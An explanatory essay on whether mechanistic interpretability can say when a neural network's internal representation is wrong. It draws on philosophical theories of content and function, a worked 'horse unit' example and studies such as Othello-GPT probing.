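# Whether a mechanistic description of a trained network can say when its representations are wrong

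## What a mechanistic description says and what a verdict of error adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers pick out parts of a network, find out which inputs activate each part, and change parts to see what happens to the output. This gives them a mechanistic description, which is an account of the network's parts, what activates them and what they cause. Readers of such a description often also want to know whether an internal state is wrong, for example because the part of an image network that responds to horses has just responded to something else, or whether a part has broken. To judge that, they need a standard for what the part should be doing, besides the description. Philosophers have argued for decades about where such a standard could come from for brains, and much of that argument also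 applies to artificial networks.

### How a network gets its parts

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple steps. It takes in numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or codes for pieces of text, and passes them through layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers *x* by a grid of weights *W*, adds constants *b*, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, which gives *a* = σ(*Wx* + *b*). The numbers in *a* are called activations, and each position in that list is a unit, or neuron. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

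Engineers start with random weights and choose a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from a target. For a denoising network, which cleans up grainy pictures, they can take a clear photograph, add noise to it, and use the average squared difference between the pixels of the network's output and those of the original as the loss. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight *w*, a computer calculates how the loss *L* would change if *w* increased slightly, then shifts *w* in the direction that lowers *L*: *w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size. This loss compares pixels and has no term for horses, so if the finished network has a part that responds to horses, that is presumably because such a part helped to lower the loss.

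Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, go through two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights using example answers and rewards for responses that people or other models rate highly. The developer has therefore trained the model to do two things, and neither settles what the model represents internally. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people design the learning procedure but leave open what the network learns from it.

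### What interpretability researchers produce

Interpretability researchers try to fill in that missing part afterward. Their basic unit is the feature, a direction or pattern in a network's activations that they treat as one piece of information. Single neurons often make poor units because many are polysemantic, responding strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers therefore look for directions that run across many neurons. The product *φ*·*h* of such a direction *φ* and the list of activations *h* gives roughly how strongly the feature is present. Researchers commonly find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild *h* from a few entries in a much larger dictionary *D* (*h* ≈ *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero).

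Researchers use the word "feature" for several things, including neurons, directions and the nodes of a circuit (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point to a more troublesome ambiguity in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The word sometimes refers to a thing inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle (the internal item) from the content (what the item is about). The distinction matters when asking whether a feature is wrong, because a direction in activation space can be false only in what it represents, as when its activity signals a horse and the input contains none.

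A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one identifiable computation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the network's activations. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers use interventions and observe the effect on the output. They ablate a component (switch it off), patch it (replace its activation with the one it had on another input), or steer the model (push its activations along a chosen direction).

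Barez and colleagues give an idealised example in which a neuron's activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down moves the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. They would conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. Everything in this example concerns what the neuron does, or would do if someone interfered with it. Much circuit research is similar. Researchers looking for the circuit behind a capability count a candidate as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a set of relevant queries. If the model gets some of those queries wrong, a faithful circuit should presumably get them wrong too.

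### Content, misrepresentation and malfunction

Machine-learning engineers call almost any internal encoding a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage in engineering but note that philosophers usually require more than correlation. In the stronger sense, a representation has content, which means that it is about something, and what it is about determines when it is correct. That thing need not be present or even real. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, allow for a state that stands in for an imagined unicorn. A state misrepresents when it occurs and its correctness condition is not met.

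*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes three conditions from the philosophical literature. For an internal state R to represent a property P in some task, R must carry information about P, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for R to misrepresent P. Researchers can test the first condition with probes and the second with interventions. The third is harder to measure, because a researcher has to know what R should track before she can recognise a case where it fails to. By these conditions, a state that could never be wrong isn't a representation, so calling a direction "the horse representation" in this strong sense assumes that there is a standard for what it should track.

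The corresponding error for a component is malfunction, which is a failure to perform its function. "Function" here has the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood, and this remains its function even when the heart stops. A standard of error is whatever makes a state or component wrong, rather than just different from what someone expected.

### The cow at night

In an old example from the philosophy of mind, someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, 2025), a dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher, applies the example to a neural network. The thought experiment involves a denoising network with an activation vector for the concept of a horse (a "horse unit"). When someone feeds the network a picture of a cow at night, the horse unit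 becomes active, and the network cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. Wentworth warns that a single vector for "horse" is probably an oversimplification.

Most people would say the horse unit has made a mistake, and Wentworth and Petersen ask what could make that true. Suppose a researcher takes the unit to represent whatever its activity carries the most information about. The activity correlates with horses, but it correlates even better with the wider category "horse, or cow at night", so by this rule the unit represents the wider category. The cow in the picture belongs to that category, so the unit's response counts as correct. The researcher can explain away any other apparent error in the same way, by adding the input that caused it to the category. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren illustrate it with a horse in poor light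 that triggers a "dog" state.

Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They argue that if any state that carries information counts as a representation, there is no principle for identifying misrepresentations. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image. She reaches left for an object on her right, and we would naturally say that her visual system has misplaced it. But her internal states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so a researcher who measured only that dependence would find no error.

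This creates a practical problem for interpretability. A researcher who had found the true horse unit would see it respond to horses, to some cows and perhaps to other things in bad light, and she might well classify it as polysemantic. Wentworth observes that in the hypothetical case the unit represents only horses and is sometimes wrong. The researcher's records would look the same if the unit were polysemantic.

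When an image classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, people have reason to call it wrong because they know what the labels are for. Petersen argues that this standard belongs to the people, just as a false sentence in Wikipedia is false only because of how its readers understand it. But the project he describes requires a state that misrepresents "by its own lights". A naturalistic theory of content tries to explain, from physical facts alone, how any state comes to be about anything. If the standard of correctness came from an interpreter, the theorist would also have to explain how the interpreter's thoughts get their content.

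In the dialogue, Wentworth suggests attributing a function to the horse unit, perhaps one it gets from training, so that misrepresentation counts as a kind of malfunction. He presents this as one way to tackle the problem and says he is not committed to it.

### Three failures that people run together

The cow example is persuasive partly because several things seem to go wrong at once. The network labels a cow as a horse, which is a wrong output. The horse unit is active with no horse in the picture, which is a false internal state. And one may suspect that whatever drives the unit is a broken component. Almost any one or two of these can occur without the rest.

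A false state need not lead to a wrong output. A commenter under Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue notes that later circuitry might correct a faulty detector's errors, so that the model as a whole never acts on them. A wrong output can also arise without a false state, which Baker and colleagues call misuse. In the prism glasses example, the visual system still carries the information about where the object is, and the error arises in how that information guides the reach.

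False states are harder to distinguish from broken components. Suppose the horse unit responds to the night picture because, since training ended, it has always responded to dark four-legged outlines of a certain build. An engineer looking for damage would find none. The unit has malfunctioned if its function is to respond to horses, but if its function is to respond to horse-like outlines, it has worked perfectly and the lighting is to blame. Petersen treats misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction, so any unit whose function is to represent horses has malfunctioned in this case. That seems fine as a definition, but it leaves the engineer without a word for the difference between a sound part in bad light and a part that has stopped working. In the simpler reverse case, a horse unit stuck at its maximum is broken, but its state is true whenever there is a horse in the picture.

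Calling an output wrong requires choosing a standard, even though the training loss supplies a target that seems to make such errors easy to identify. A language model that continues a flat-earther's forum post with "the earth is flat" may have predicted the next tokens very well. Its output is then good by the pre-training loss but false about the earth, and which standard counts depends on what someone wanted the model for.

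### The sceptical argument

Wentworth and Petersen direct their complaint at correlational methods, and they describe current interpretability as mostly correlational. That undersells the field somewhat. Barez and colleagues build causal relevance into their very definition of a feature, so that a direction which only correlates with horses wouldn't qualify. A sceptic can grant this and widen the complaint to cover interventions too:

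1. A mechanistic description is an account of what a network's parts do, and of what they would do under interventions.
2. A standard of error fixes what those parts should do, or what should be the case when they are active.
3. The same activity, actual and possible, fits many standards, and these standards yield different verdicts.
4. So the mechanistic description alone does not specify a standard, and nobody can derive a verdict of error from it alone.

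The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A complete record of the horse unit would show that it becomes active for horses and for cows in the dark, and that its activity makes the output more horse-like. Whether its response to the cows is an error depends on when it should be active. The response is an error if the unit should be active only for horses, but not if it should be active for both horses and cows in the dark. If it should be active whenever a more horse-like output lowers the average pixel loss, the verdict depends on how often dark shapes of this kind were horses in the training photographs, and the response may have been right.

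*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes the same point more carefully. A network that compares pairs of items might, on one pair that differs, go into the state that normally accompanies "same". It would then almost match an algorithm that compares every pair correctly, and exactly match one that does so except for treating that pair as the same. The network has misrepresented the pair if we describe it by the first algorithm, but has done what the algorithm requires if we describe it by the second. The paper concludes that misrepresentation seems to depend on being able to prioritise some causal descriptions over others, possibly even when they are less accurate.

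The argument's conclusion is only that establishing an error requires something beyond the mechanistic description, which leaves open whether networks contain errors. The argument also depends on where the description stops. A person who counts the training history as part of the mechanism has a richer description than premise 1 allows for, and premise 3 would have to be argued again for that description. Other critics can attack premise 3 as it stands, by arguing that some fact about causal roles or about the algorithm inside the network favours one standard over its rivals. "It fits" is a weak test, and "horse, or cow at night" does look like a gerrymandered thing for a unit to represent. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether that impression reflects a fact about the network or a human taste in categories.

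The argument is about what makes a representation wrong, not how hard errors are to find. Williams and colleagues distinguish what grounds a state's content from the methods for working out what that content is, and the same distinction applies to error. A doctor can detect a failing heart with a stethoscope, but a better stethoscope wouldn't tell her what hearts are for. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to flag when the horse unit is wrong. She needs labelled examples, and whoever labels them has to decide first that responses to cows at night count as mistakes. The probe might be accurate and very useful, but its standard of error would come from those labels.

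Some problems that look like the disjunction problem are problems of detection. Another point from the comments under Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue is that if a sparse autoencoder's "cat" feature also responds to raccoons, the fault may lie in the autoencoder, and the network's own cat detector may respond only to cats. Better tools would resolve that case, but not the case of the cow at night. A researcher with flawless tools and a record of the horse unit's response to every possible picture could still read the unit either as a horse detector that sometimes errs or as a detector of horses and night-time cows that never errs.

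## Correlations and interventions as the source of content

The most direct way to settle what the horse unit represents is to look at when it has been active. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because trees usually add one ring a year, and smoke carries information about fire because fires produce smoke. Informational theories of content try to explain what thoughts represent in terms of relations like these. Fred Dretske gave the best-known version in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*.

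Dretske's basic relation is indication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives his definition in a later, modified form, in which an event of type R indicates a condition C if C holds and the probability of C given R is one, provided certain background conditions are in place. Indication can't be wrong under this definition, because smoke doesn't indicate fire when there is no fire, even if an onlooker concludes that there is one. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is healthy, whereas spots indicate measles only if she has it. A horse detector that can be wrong must be like the sentence and keep its content when there is no horse.

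The crude causal theory is meant to explain content by causes alone. On this theory, a state R represents Fs if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of R. Anything else that ever causes R then becomes part of what R represents. Fodor set out this difficulty, called the disjunction problem, in *Psychosemantics* (1987).

### The horse unit in numbers

Take 1,000 images, of which 500 show horses, 450 show cows by day and 50 show cows at night. The horse unit fires on 490 of the horses, none of the daytime cows and 45 of the night-time cows. A researcher wants the label that goes best with the firing. The usual measure is mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the label *L* reduces her uncertainty about whether the unit fires (*F*):

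*I*(*F*; *L*) = *H*(*F*) − *H*(*F* | *L*), with *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The unit fires on 535 of 1,000 images, so *H*(*F*) = *H*(0.535) ≈ 0.996 bits. She then learns whether each image shows a horse. Among the 500 horses the unit fires 98% of the time, which leaves *H*(0.98) ≈ 0.141 bits of uncertainty. Among the 500 other images it fires 9% of the time, which leaves *H*(0.09) ≈ 0.436 bits. The average is 0.289 bits, so "horse" shares 0.996 − 0.289 ≈ 0.71 bits with the firing.

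The label "horse or cow at night" covers 550 images, and the unit fires on 535 of them, leaving *H*(535/550) ≈ 0.181 bits of uncertainty about whether it fires. It never fires on the other 450, so no uncertainty remains there. The weighted average is 0.55 × 0.181 ≈ 0.099 bits, and the shared information is 0.996 − 0.099 ≈ 0.90 bits.

| Label | Images it covers | Covered but no firing | Firing but not covered | Shared information |
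| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 500 | 10 | 45 | 0.71 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 550 | 15 | 0 | 0.90 bits |
| One of the 535 images that set the unit off | 535 | 0 | 0 | 0.996 bits |

The wider label scores higher because the unit errs on it 15 times rather than 55. The last row takes this to its end, with a label that nobody would take seriously and on which the unit never errs. Best fit favours the label on which the unit makes the fewest mistakes, so a researcher who uses it to choose the content has already explained away most of the errors she might have wanted to find. (Mutual information has a further oddity. A unit that fired on exactly the 500 images without horses would share a full bit with the label "horse", even though a horse detector that behaved that way would be wrong every time.)

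Dretske's stricter relation gives the same ranking. In this collection, the probability of a horse given that the unit fires is 490/535, or about 0.92, while the probability of a horse or a cow at night is exactly one. The relation requires a probability of one, so the firing indicates "horse or cow at night" but not "horse".

A theorist could relax the definition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that other notions of carrying information might not require the information to be true. Mutual information is one of them. Because it is an average, a unit can have high mutual information with "horse" while firing at a few cows. This allows for error under any given label, but it doesn't determine which label is right.

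Comparing several networks doesn't help much either. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models converge on similar internal structures because they all approximate one reality. The evidence for it comes from kernel alignment, which measures whether pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another. Two networks that both group night-time cows with horses would align perfectly on those pictures. The score would be the same whether both mistook the cows for horses or both had a category that includes horses and night-time cows. Landau and Keren also report a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, who found that chance correlations become more common as models grow. Many of the reported alignment effects disappeared once they controlled for this.

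### Attempts to rule out the wider label

Closeness alone favours the label "horse or cow at night" over "horse", because the unit's error rate is 1.5% on the wider label and 5.5% on the narrower one. An engineer would probably still call the unit a horse detector and treat the 45 stray firings as noise, since nearly every detector is approximate and nobody thinks that a smoke alarm means "smoke or steam from the shower". But the unit approximates both labels, so its being approximate is no reason to prefer "horse".

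If the engineer penalised complicated labels by their length, "horse or cow at night" would still beat "horse" over 1,000 images. The wider label improves the fit by about 0.19 bits an image, which shortens a description of when the unit fires by about 190 bits. The extra words add only 128 bits, even at a wasteful eight bits per character. With more images, the reduction grows while the label stays the same length. A penalty heavy enough to favour "horse" would have to reflect something besides length, such as a preference for biological categories, and would need its own justification.

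Baker and colleagues describe a better-motivated way of treating near misses as errors. Suppose the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, responds the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If carrying information is all that matters, the region represents "face or outlet". If the region serves the task of identifying other humans, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. They also consider limits on whatever reads the region. Faces and outlets may produce different patterns, but a linear decoder, which can only separate patterns with a flat boundary, will put some outlets on the wrong side. Both versions rely on a task to define error, because an outlet is on the wrong side only if the decoder is supposed to sort faces from other things. Inaccuracy can also be useful for a task. Baker and colleagues mention a predator signal with many false alarms,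 which may serve an animal well because fleeing from nothing does much less harm than failing to flee.

Another fix is to determine content only from what happens in good conditions. Dennis Stampe proposed something like this in 1977, and it seems to suit the horse unit, which goes wrong in the dark. But if the researcher drops the 50 pictures of cows at night, the labels "horse" and "horse or cow at night" cover the same images, so both have the same mutual information with the unit's firing, about 0.92 bits. A defender of ideal conditions would reply that only horses can set off the unit in good light, so it means "horse" and keeps that meaning after dark.

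The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out two difficulties that Fodor raised for that reply in 1984. The unit might mean "horse in good light" instead of "horse". Or it might mean "horse" in good light but "horse or cow" in bad light, as its behaviour there suggests. The reply also has to specify which conditions are good. Darkness is normal for a camera that photographs wildlife only at night. Someone who has already decided that the unit is for recognising horses can call darkness a bad condition, but the reply was meant to supply that decision.

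Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) does get the expected answer from a record of activity. It applies to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, and assigns a state to the kind whose members set it off at the highest rate. Horses set off the unit 98% of the time, and cows, by day and night together, 9% of the time. "Cow at night" isn't a natural kind, so it doesn't compete. The unit therefore means "horse", and its 45 responses to cows were errors. This is by far the best result so far, but it depends mostly on the restriction to natural kinds, and many of the features that interpretability researchers study concern bridges or grammar, which aren't natural kinds. The theory is also unreliable when a kind is rare. If the collection also included three zebras and the unit fired on all of them, zebras would score 100%. The unit would then mean "zebra", and its 490 responses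 to horses would count as errors.

Fodor's own repair looks at how the causes depend on one another. According to his theory of asymmetric dependence, the unit means "horse" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses set off the unit.
2. Anything else that sets it off does so only because horses do, while horses would still set it off if the other things did not.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and isn't a matter of which link came first.

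On this theory, cows at night activate the unit because they look like horses. If horses stopped activating it, cows at night would stop too, but horses would still activate it even if cows at night did not.

A trained network is a good place to test this, since a researcher can cut connections one at a time. Suppose horses activate the unit through a mane detector, and cows at night activate it through a detector of dark outlines. If she cuts the connection from the mane detector, horses no longer activate the unit but cows at night still do, so the link with cows does not depend on the link with horses. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that this holds generally, because part of the mechanism behind the law that supposedly fixes content belongs to that law alone and can be removed without disrupting the other laws.

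The theory does no better if horses and cows both activate the unit through one shared detector. Suppose the detector responds to a horse-like pattern of pixels. If horses looked different, they would no longer activate the unit, but the pattern still would. The laws connecting horses and cows to the unit therefore depend on the law connecting the pattern to it, so on this theory the unit represents the pattern. The picture of the cow contains that pattern, so the unit is right again.

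Adams and Aizawa raised a further objection in 1994 that is a particular problem for neural networks. Drugs and microelectrodes can cause a brain state independently of the things it is supposed to be about. The counterpart in a network is steering, where a researcher activates the horse unit directly by writing a large value into it. The researcher could do this even if no horse had ever activated the unit. Almost any unit would therefore fail Fodor's second condition.

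Fodor's third condition rules out a historical explanation of the dependence, such as that training built the unit in response to horses and the night-time cows came later. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell does so because food made it salivate first, but its salivation doesn't mean "food", which is why Fodor included the condition. A theory that relies on how the unit came about is a different theory, and has to explain which parts of the history count.

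### What interventions add

The evidence so far has concerned what causes a state. Interventions show what effects the state has. One of the best-known demonstrations uses Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves written only as the names of squares. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

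The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares (empty, black or white) from the model's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses these probes as its case study for informational theories, which explain why a successful probe would be evidence of representation. Li's probes succeeded only when they were nonlinear, so they did some computing of their own and may have extracted information that the model never used.

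So the team intervened partway through a game, changing the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, and then ran the rest of the network. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This happened even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce.

That is strong evidence that the model uses its board state. It also shows that the model can use a false one. The altered state doesn't match the game in progress, and a state that describes an unreachable board doesn't match any possible game, yet the later layers process it as they would a true one. Researchers can tell that the state is false because they can work out the real board from the moves and the rules of Othello.

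In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reinterpreted the directions inside the model. They found that linear probes do very well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Pushing the activations along these directions also changes the predicted moves in the expected way. Because the players alternate, the direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so someone who took it for a black-disc detector would find it wrong about half the time.

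Nanda and colleagues in effect removed the errors by changing the label, just as someone could by replacing "horse" with "horse or cow at night". Yet almost everyone would say that they had discovered what the direction represents. One difference is that "mine" is a simple category. A more important difference is that the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, so the new label explains how the model predicts them. That is a good reason to prefer the new label, but it depends on what the model is supposed to be doing.

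### Three tests and the label they need

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) combines correlation, use and error into a set of tests for representation. In one of her examples, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. To assess that explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to misrepresent it.

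In her set-up, a system *S* performs a task *D*, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. For an input *s*, the activations at a chosen point are *h*(*s*), and the pattern of activations over the whole task is *h*(*D*) = {*h*(*s*) | *s* ∈ *D*}. *Z* is a set of labels, such as parts of speech. Her criteria apply the familiar conditions of information, use and misrepresentation to this set-up: *h*(*D*) bears information about *Z*, *S* uses this information to perform *D*, and *h*(*s*) could in principle misrepresent *Z* for some input *s* in *D*.

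Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition. She checks for information with a probe, for use with an intervention she calls "ablate", and for misrepresentation with interventions she calls "modify" and "correct".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate the criteria in a form closer to everyday interpretability work. Information requires that the mutual information *I*(*h*(*x*); *Z*) be high enough for someone to train a successful probe. Use requires that the model do worse at its task when a researcher removes the information about *Z* from *h*(*x*). Their test for misrepresentation is a patch. The researcher takes an input *x* whose activations hold no useful information about *Z*, and an input *s* whose activations do. She copies that information from *h*(*s*) into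 *h*(*x*), and checks whether the model becomes more likely to mistake *x* for something with the property *Z*. In symbols, the test is whether

P(model treats *x* as *Z* | *h*(*x*) ← *h*(*s*)) > P(model treats *x* as *Z*)

The horse unit would presumably pass all of this. If a researcher copied its activation from a picture of a horse into the network's processing of a picture of a chair, the network would start to clean up the chair as if it were a horse. But the unit passes equally well when *Z* is "horse or cow at night". The wider label has more mutual information with the unit's firing, and removing the unit's information harms the same outputs. The patched chair is neither a horse nor a cow at night, so the network has mistaken it for a *Z* under either label.

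So once someone has said what a state represents, the patching test can show that the state is able to misrepresent, but not that it misrepresented the cow. The test also creates its errors artificially, by copying an activation from one picture into the network's processing of another, and the result is a mistake under every label that excludes chairs.

Harding explicitly assumes that each input *s* has a "true label distribution" *p*_Z(*s*), and she trains her probes on pairs of activations and true labels. This assumption is harmless for parts of speech, because facts about English make "waltzes" a noun in that sentence, whatever BERT's activations are. For the horse unit, however, the problem is to decide which of two sets of labels is the true one.

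In a later version of the paper, Harding adds that a representation is incorrect, roughly, when it leads later parts of the system to process the input as though it had a label that it doesn't have. This usually makes performance worse, and the representation is incorrect because the resulting behaviour is. This account improves on correlation because it ties the label to how the system uses the representation. But the standard of correctness now comes from the task, which Harding stipulates. She also notes that theorists disagree about inputs of a kind the system wasn't built for. Some deny that a state misrepresents when the mechanism behind it works properly and only the environment is unfavourable. On that view, the horse unit might well not be misrepresenting in the dark.

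*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. It also argues that tying every representation to a task makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. That seems fair if the aim is to find out whether a model has representations. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular representation is wrong, because without the task, Harding's account has no standard for calling it incorrect.

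*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) asks when a model's internal states should count as beliefs, and it calls her misrepresentation criterion redundant for that purpose because it already has a criterion of accuracy. Beliefs may be an easier case than the horse unit. If a researcher gives a model the sentence "Paris is in France" and looks for a state of believing it, the sentence presumably fixes what the belief would be about, whereas the horse unit has no such sentence to fix what it represents.

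### Structures that a system exploits

All these tests treat a state in isolation, or nearly so. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers a different kind of theory, on which states get their content as a group, as marks on a map do. A structural correspondence is a mapping *f* from internal states to things in the world that preserves a pattern of relations. If *R* is a relation between states and *R′* is the matching relation in the world, then *R*(*a*, *b*) holds when *R′*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) does. The two relations can be of different kinds. In rat brains, for example, strong connections between certain cells correspond to short distances between places.

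Researchers have found many such correspondences in language models. Williams describes work by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who compared the activations that colour words produce with a standard map of perceived colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant.

This suggests an appealing account of error. A street map with one church in the wrong place is still a map of the town because the rest of it fits, and that fit is what makes the church misplaced. A state in a network might likewise be wrong because it sits in the wrong position within an otherwise accurate structure. But correspondences are easy to find, and the same map corresponds perfectly to an imaginary town whose church is where the map shows it. Williams accepts that a correspondence isn't enough, and adds that the system must exploit it.

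One of the two parts of exploitation is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the internal relations. The slight differences in colour between neurons don't meet this condition, because nothing in the brain responds to them, even though someone could map the hues onto something in the world. Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in language models in work by Merullo and colleagues (2024). They extracted a vector that the model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and inserted it while the model was processing other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia", but in 37% of cases the intervention had no effect.

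The other part is success relevance, which means that the system's success has to depend on how well its internal structure matches the structure in the world. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

For language models, a more realistic rival of this kind is the statistics of how people write about the world's geography. The activations might match the geography itself, or only these statistics, which resemble it. The two sometimes differ, since people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit one structure more closely, then the other, and seeing which change increases the model's success more.

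Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues tested no rival structure. They also scored answers by whether they were true, but both models had only been pre-trained, and Williams thinks the right measure for such models is how probable the answer is as a continuation of the text.

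The same method could separate the labels "horse" and "horse or cow at night" for the horse unit, which correlation and patching couldn't do. A researcher could silence the unit on the 45 night-time cows, so that its activity fits "horse" better and the wider label worse. If the network then cleaned up those pictures more accurately, the match with horses would be what matters for success, and the original responses would count as errors. If it did worse, the wider label would be better supported. The researcher would first have to decide what counts as success.

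Williams uses an invented case to show how much depends on that decision. In it, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and nobody retrains the model. Nothing inside the model has changed, so it still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. It has failed if its task is to give the correct capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, since most people would still write "Warsaw".

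Harding would let the researcher stipulate which task is meant. Williams looks for an answer in the training that gave the model its dispositions. Pre-training rewards probable text whether or not it is true, so on his view a model with only pre-training has made no error about Poland. A model also trained on people's ratings of its answers may have made one, because the ratings partly rewarded true answers.

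## Causal roles and internal checks as the source of a standard

Harding and Williams both judge an internal state by its effect on the system's success, so both need to know what the system is doing. An established account of function in the philosophy of biology also starts with something a whole system can do, and explains each part's function as its contribution to that ability.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the standard account of what philosophers call a causal-role function. Suppose *A* is an explanation of a system *S*'s capacity to ψ. Relative to *A*, the function of a part *x* is to φ if and only if *x* can φ in *S* and *A* adequately explains *S*'s capacity to ψ partly by citing *x*'s capacity to φ. For example, the heart can pump blood, and its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system delivers oxygen to the tissues, so the heart's function relative to that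 explanation is to pump.

Researchers already search for the circuit behind a capability in much this way. If the denoising network restores horses badly after researchers ablate the horse unit, the unit has a causal role in restoring them, and researchers can identify that role without knowing how the unit arose. Weber (2026) points out in *Causal Role Theories* that Cummins departed from most earlier accounts in this respect, since on his account the heart's function doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

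Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, worried that this definition is too broad. Every drop in a glass of gin contributes to the total volume, but it would be odd to call that the drop's function. Craver therefore restricts the definition to mechanisms, whose parts act on one another in a particular arrangement and order. Stirring the gin doesn't change its volume, but swapping a body's heart and kidneys would soon stop its circulation. By this test, a circuit in a trained network looks much more like a mechanism than a simple sum of parts.

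The restriction doesn't determine which capacity to explain. The heart also makes a glub-blub noise, and Craver thinks calling this its function sounds absurd only until someone names a mechanism that the noise contributes to, such as the one by which doctors diagnose heart disease. He calls explanations of this kind "ineliminably perspectival". The horse unit's response to the cow at night contributes nothing to the network's capacity to restore pictures accurately, but it contributes a great deal to the network's capacity to turn night-time cows into horses, which is also real and which a researcher might want to explain. The interventions would support both explanations equally well.

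Craver thought that functions depend on a perspective but still hoped that the levels of a mechanism would be objective. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if functions depend on a perspective, so do the levels. If that is right, the choice of which capacity to explain affects even the list of parts, and a unit in the circuit for one capacity may be irrelevant to another.

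### A part that stops contributing

Suppose that damage leaves the horse unit stuck at zero. Most people would say that it has failed, but Cummins's definition seems to rule this out:

1. The unit has the function of signalling horses only if it is capable of signalling horses.
2. A unit stuck at zero is not capable of signalling horses.
3. So signalling horses is not its function.
4. A part malfunctions only if it has a function that it does not perform.
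5. So the unit has not malfunctioned by failing to signal horses.

The problem is more obvious when a unit is stuck at its maximum. The unit then makes every output slightly more horse-like. Since this gives it a causal role in something the damaged network can now do, the account implies that the damage has given the unit a new function.

Garson (2013) points out in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism* that functions are dispositions for Cummins, so a part that loses the disposition also loses the function. Craver answers a similar objection from Valerie Hardcastle by looking at the type of part. A diseased kidney can still be recognised as a kidney by its position, shape and connections to the renal vein and artery. Its role is to filter blood because that is what kidneys generally do.

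The type that a unit in a network belongs to is less clear. Its position is a poor guide, because an engineer who retrains the network from different random weights will probably find the unit in that position doing something unrelated. But unlike doctors, engineers have exact copies, so they can compare the stuck unit with the same unit in an undamaged copy of the network and see what the damage took away. Craver's reply therefore works rather well for damage, but it doesn't help with the cow at night, because every undamaged copy responds to the cow in the same way.

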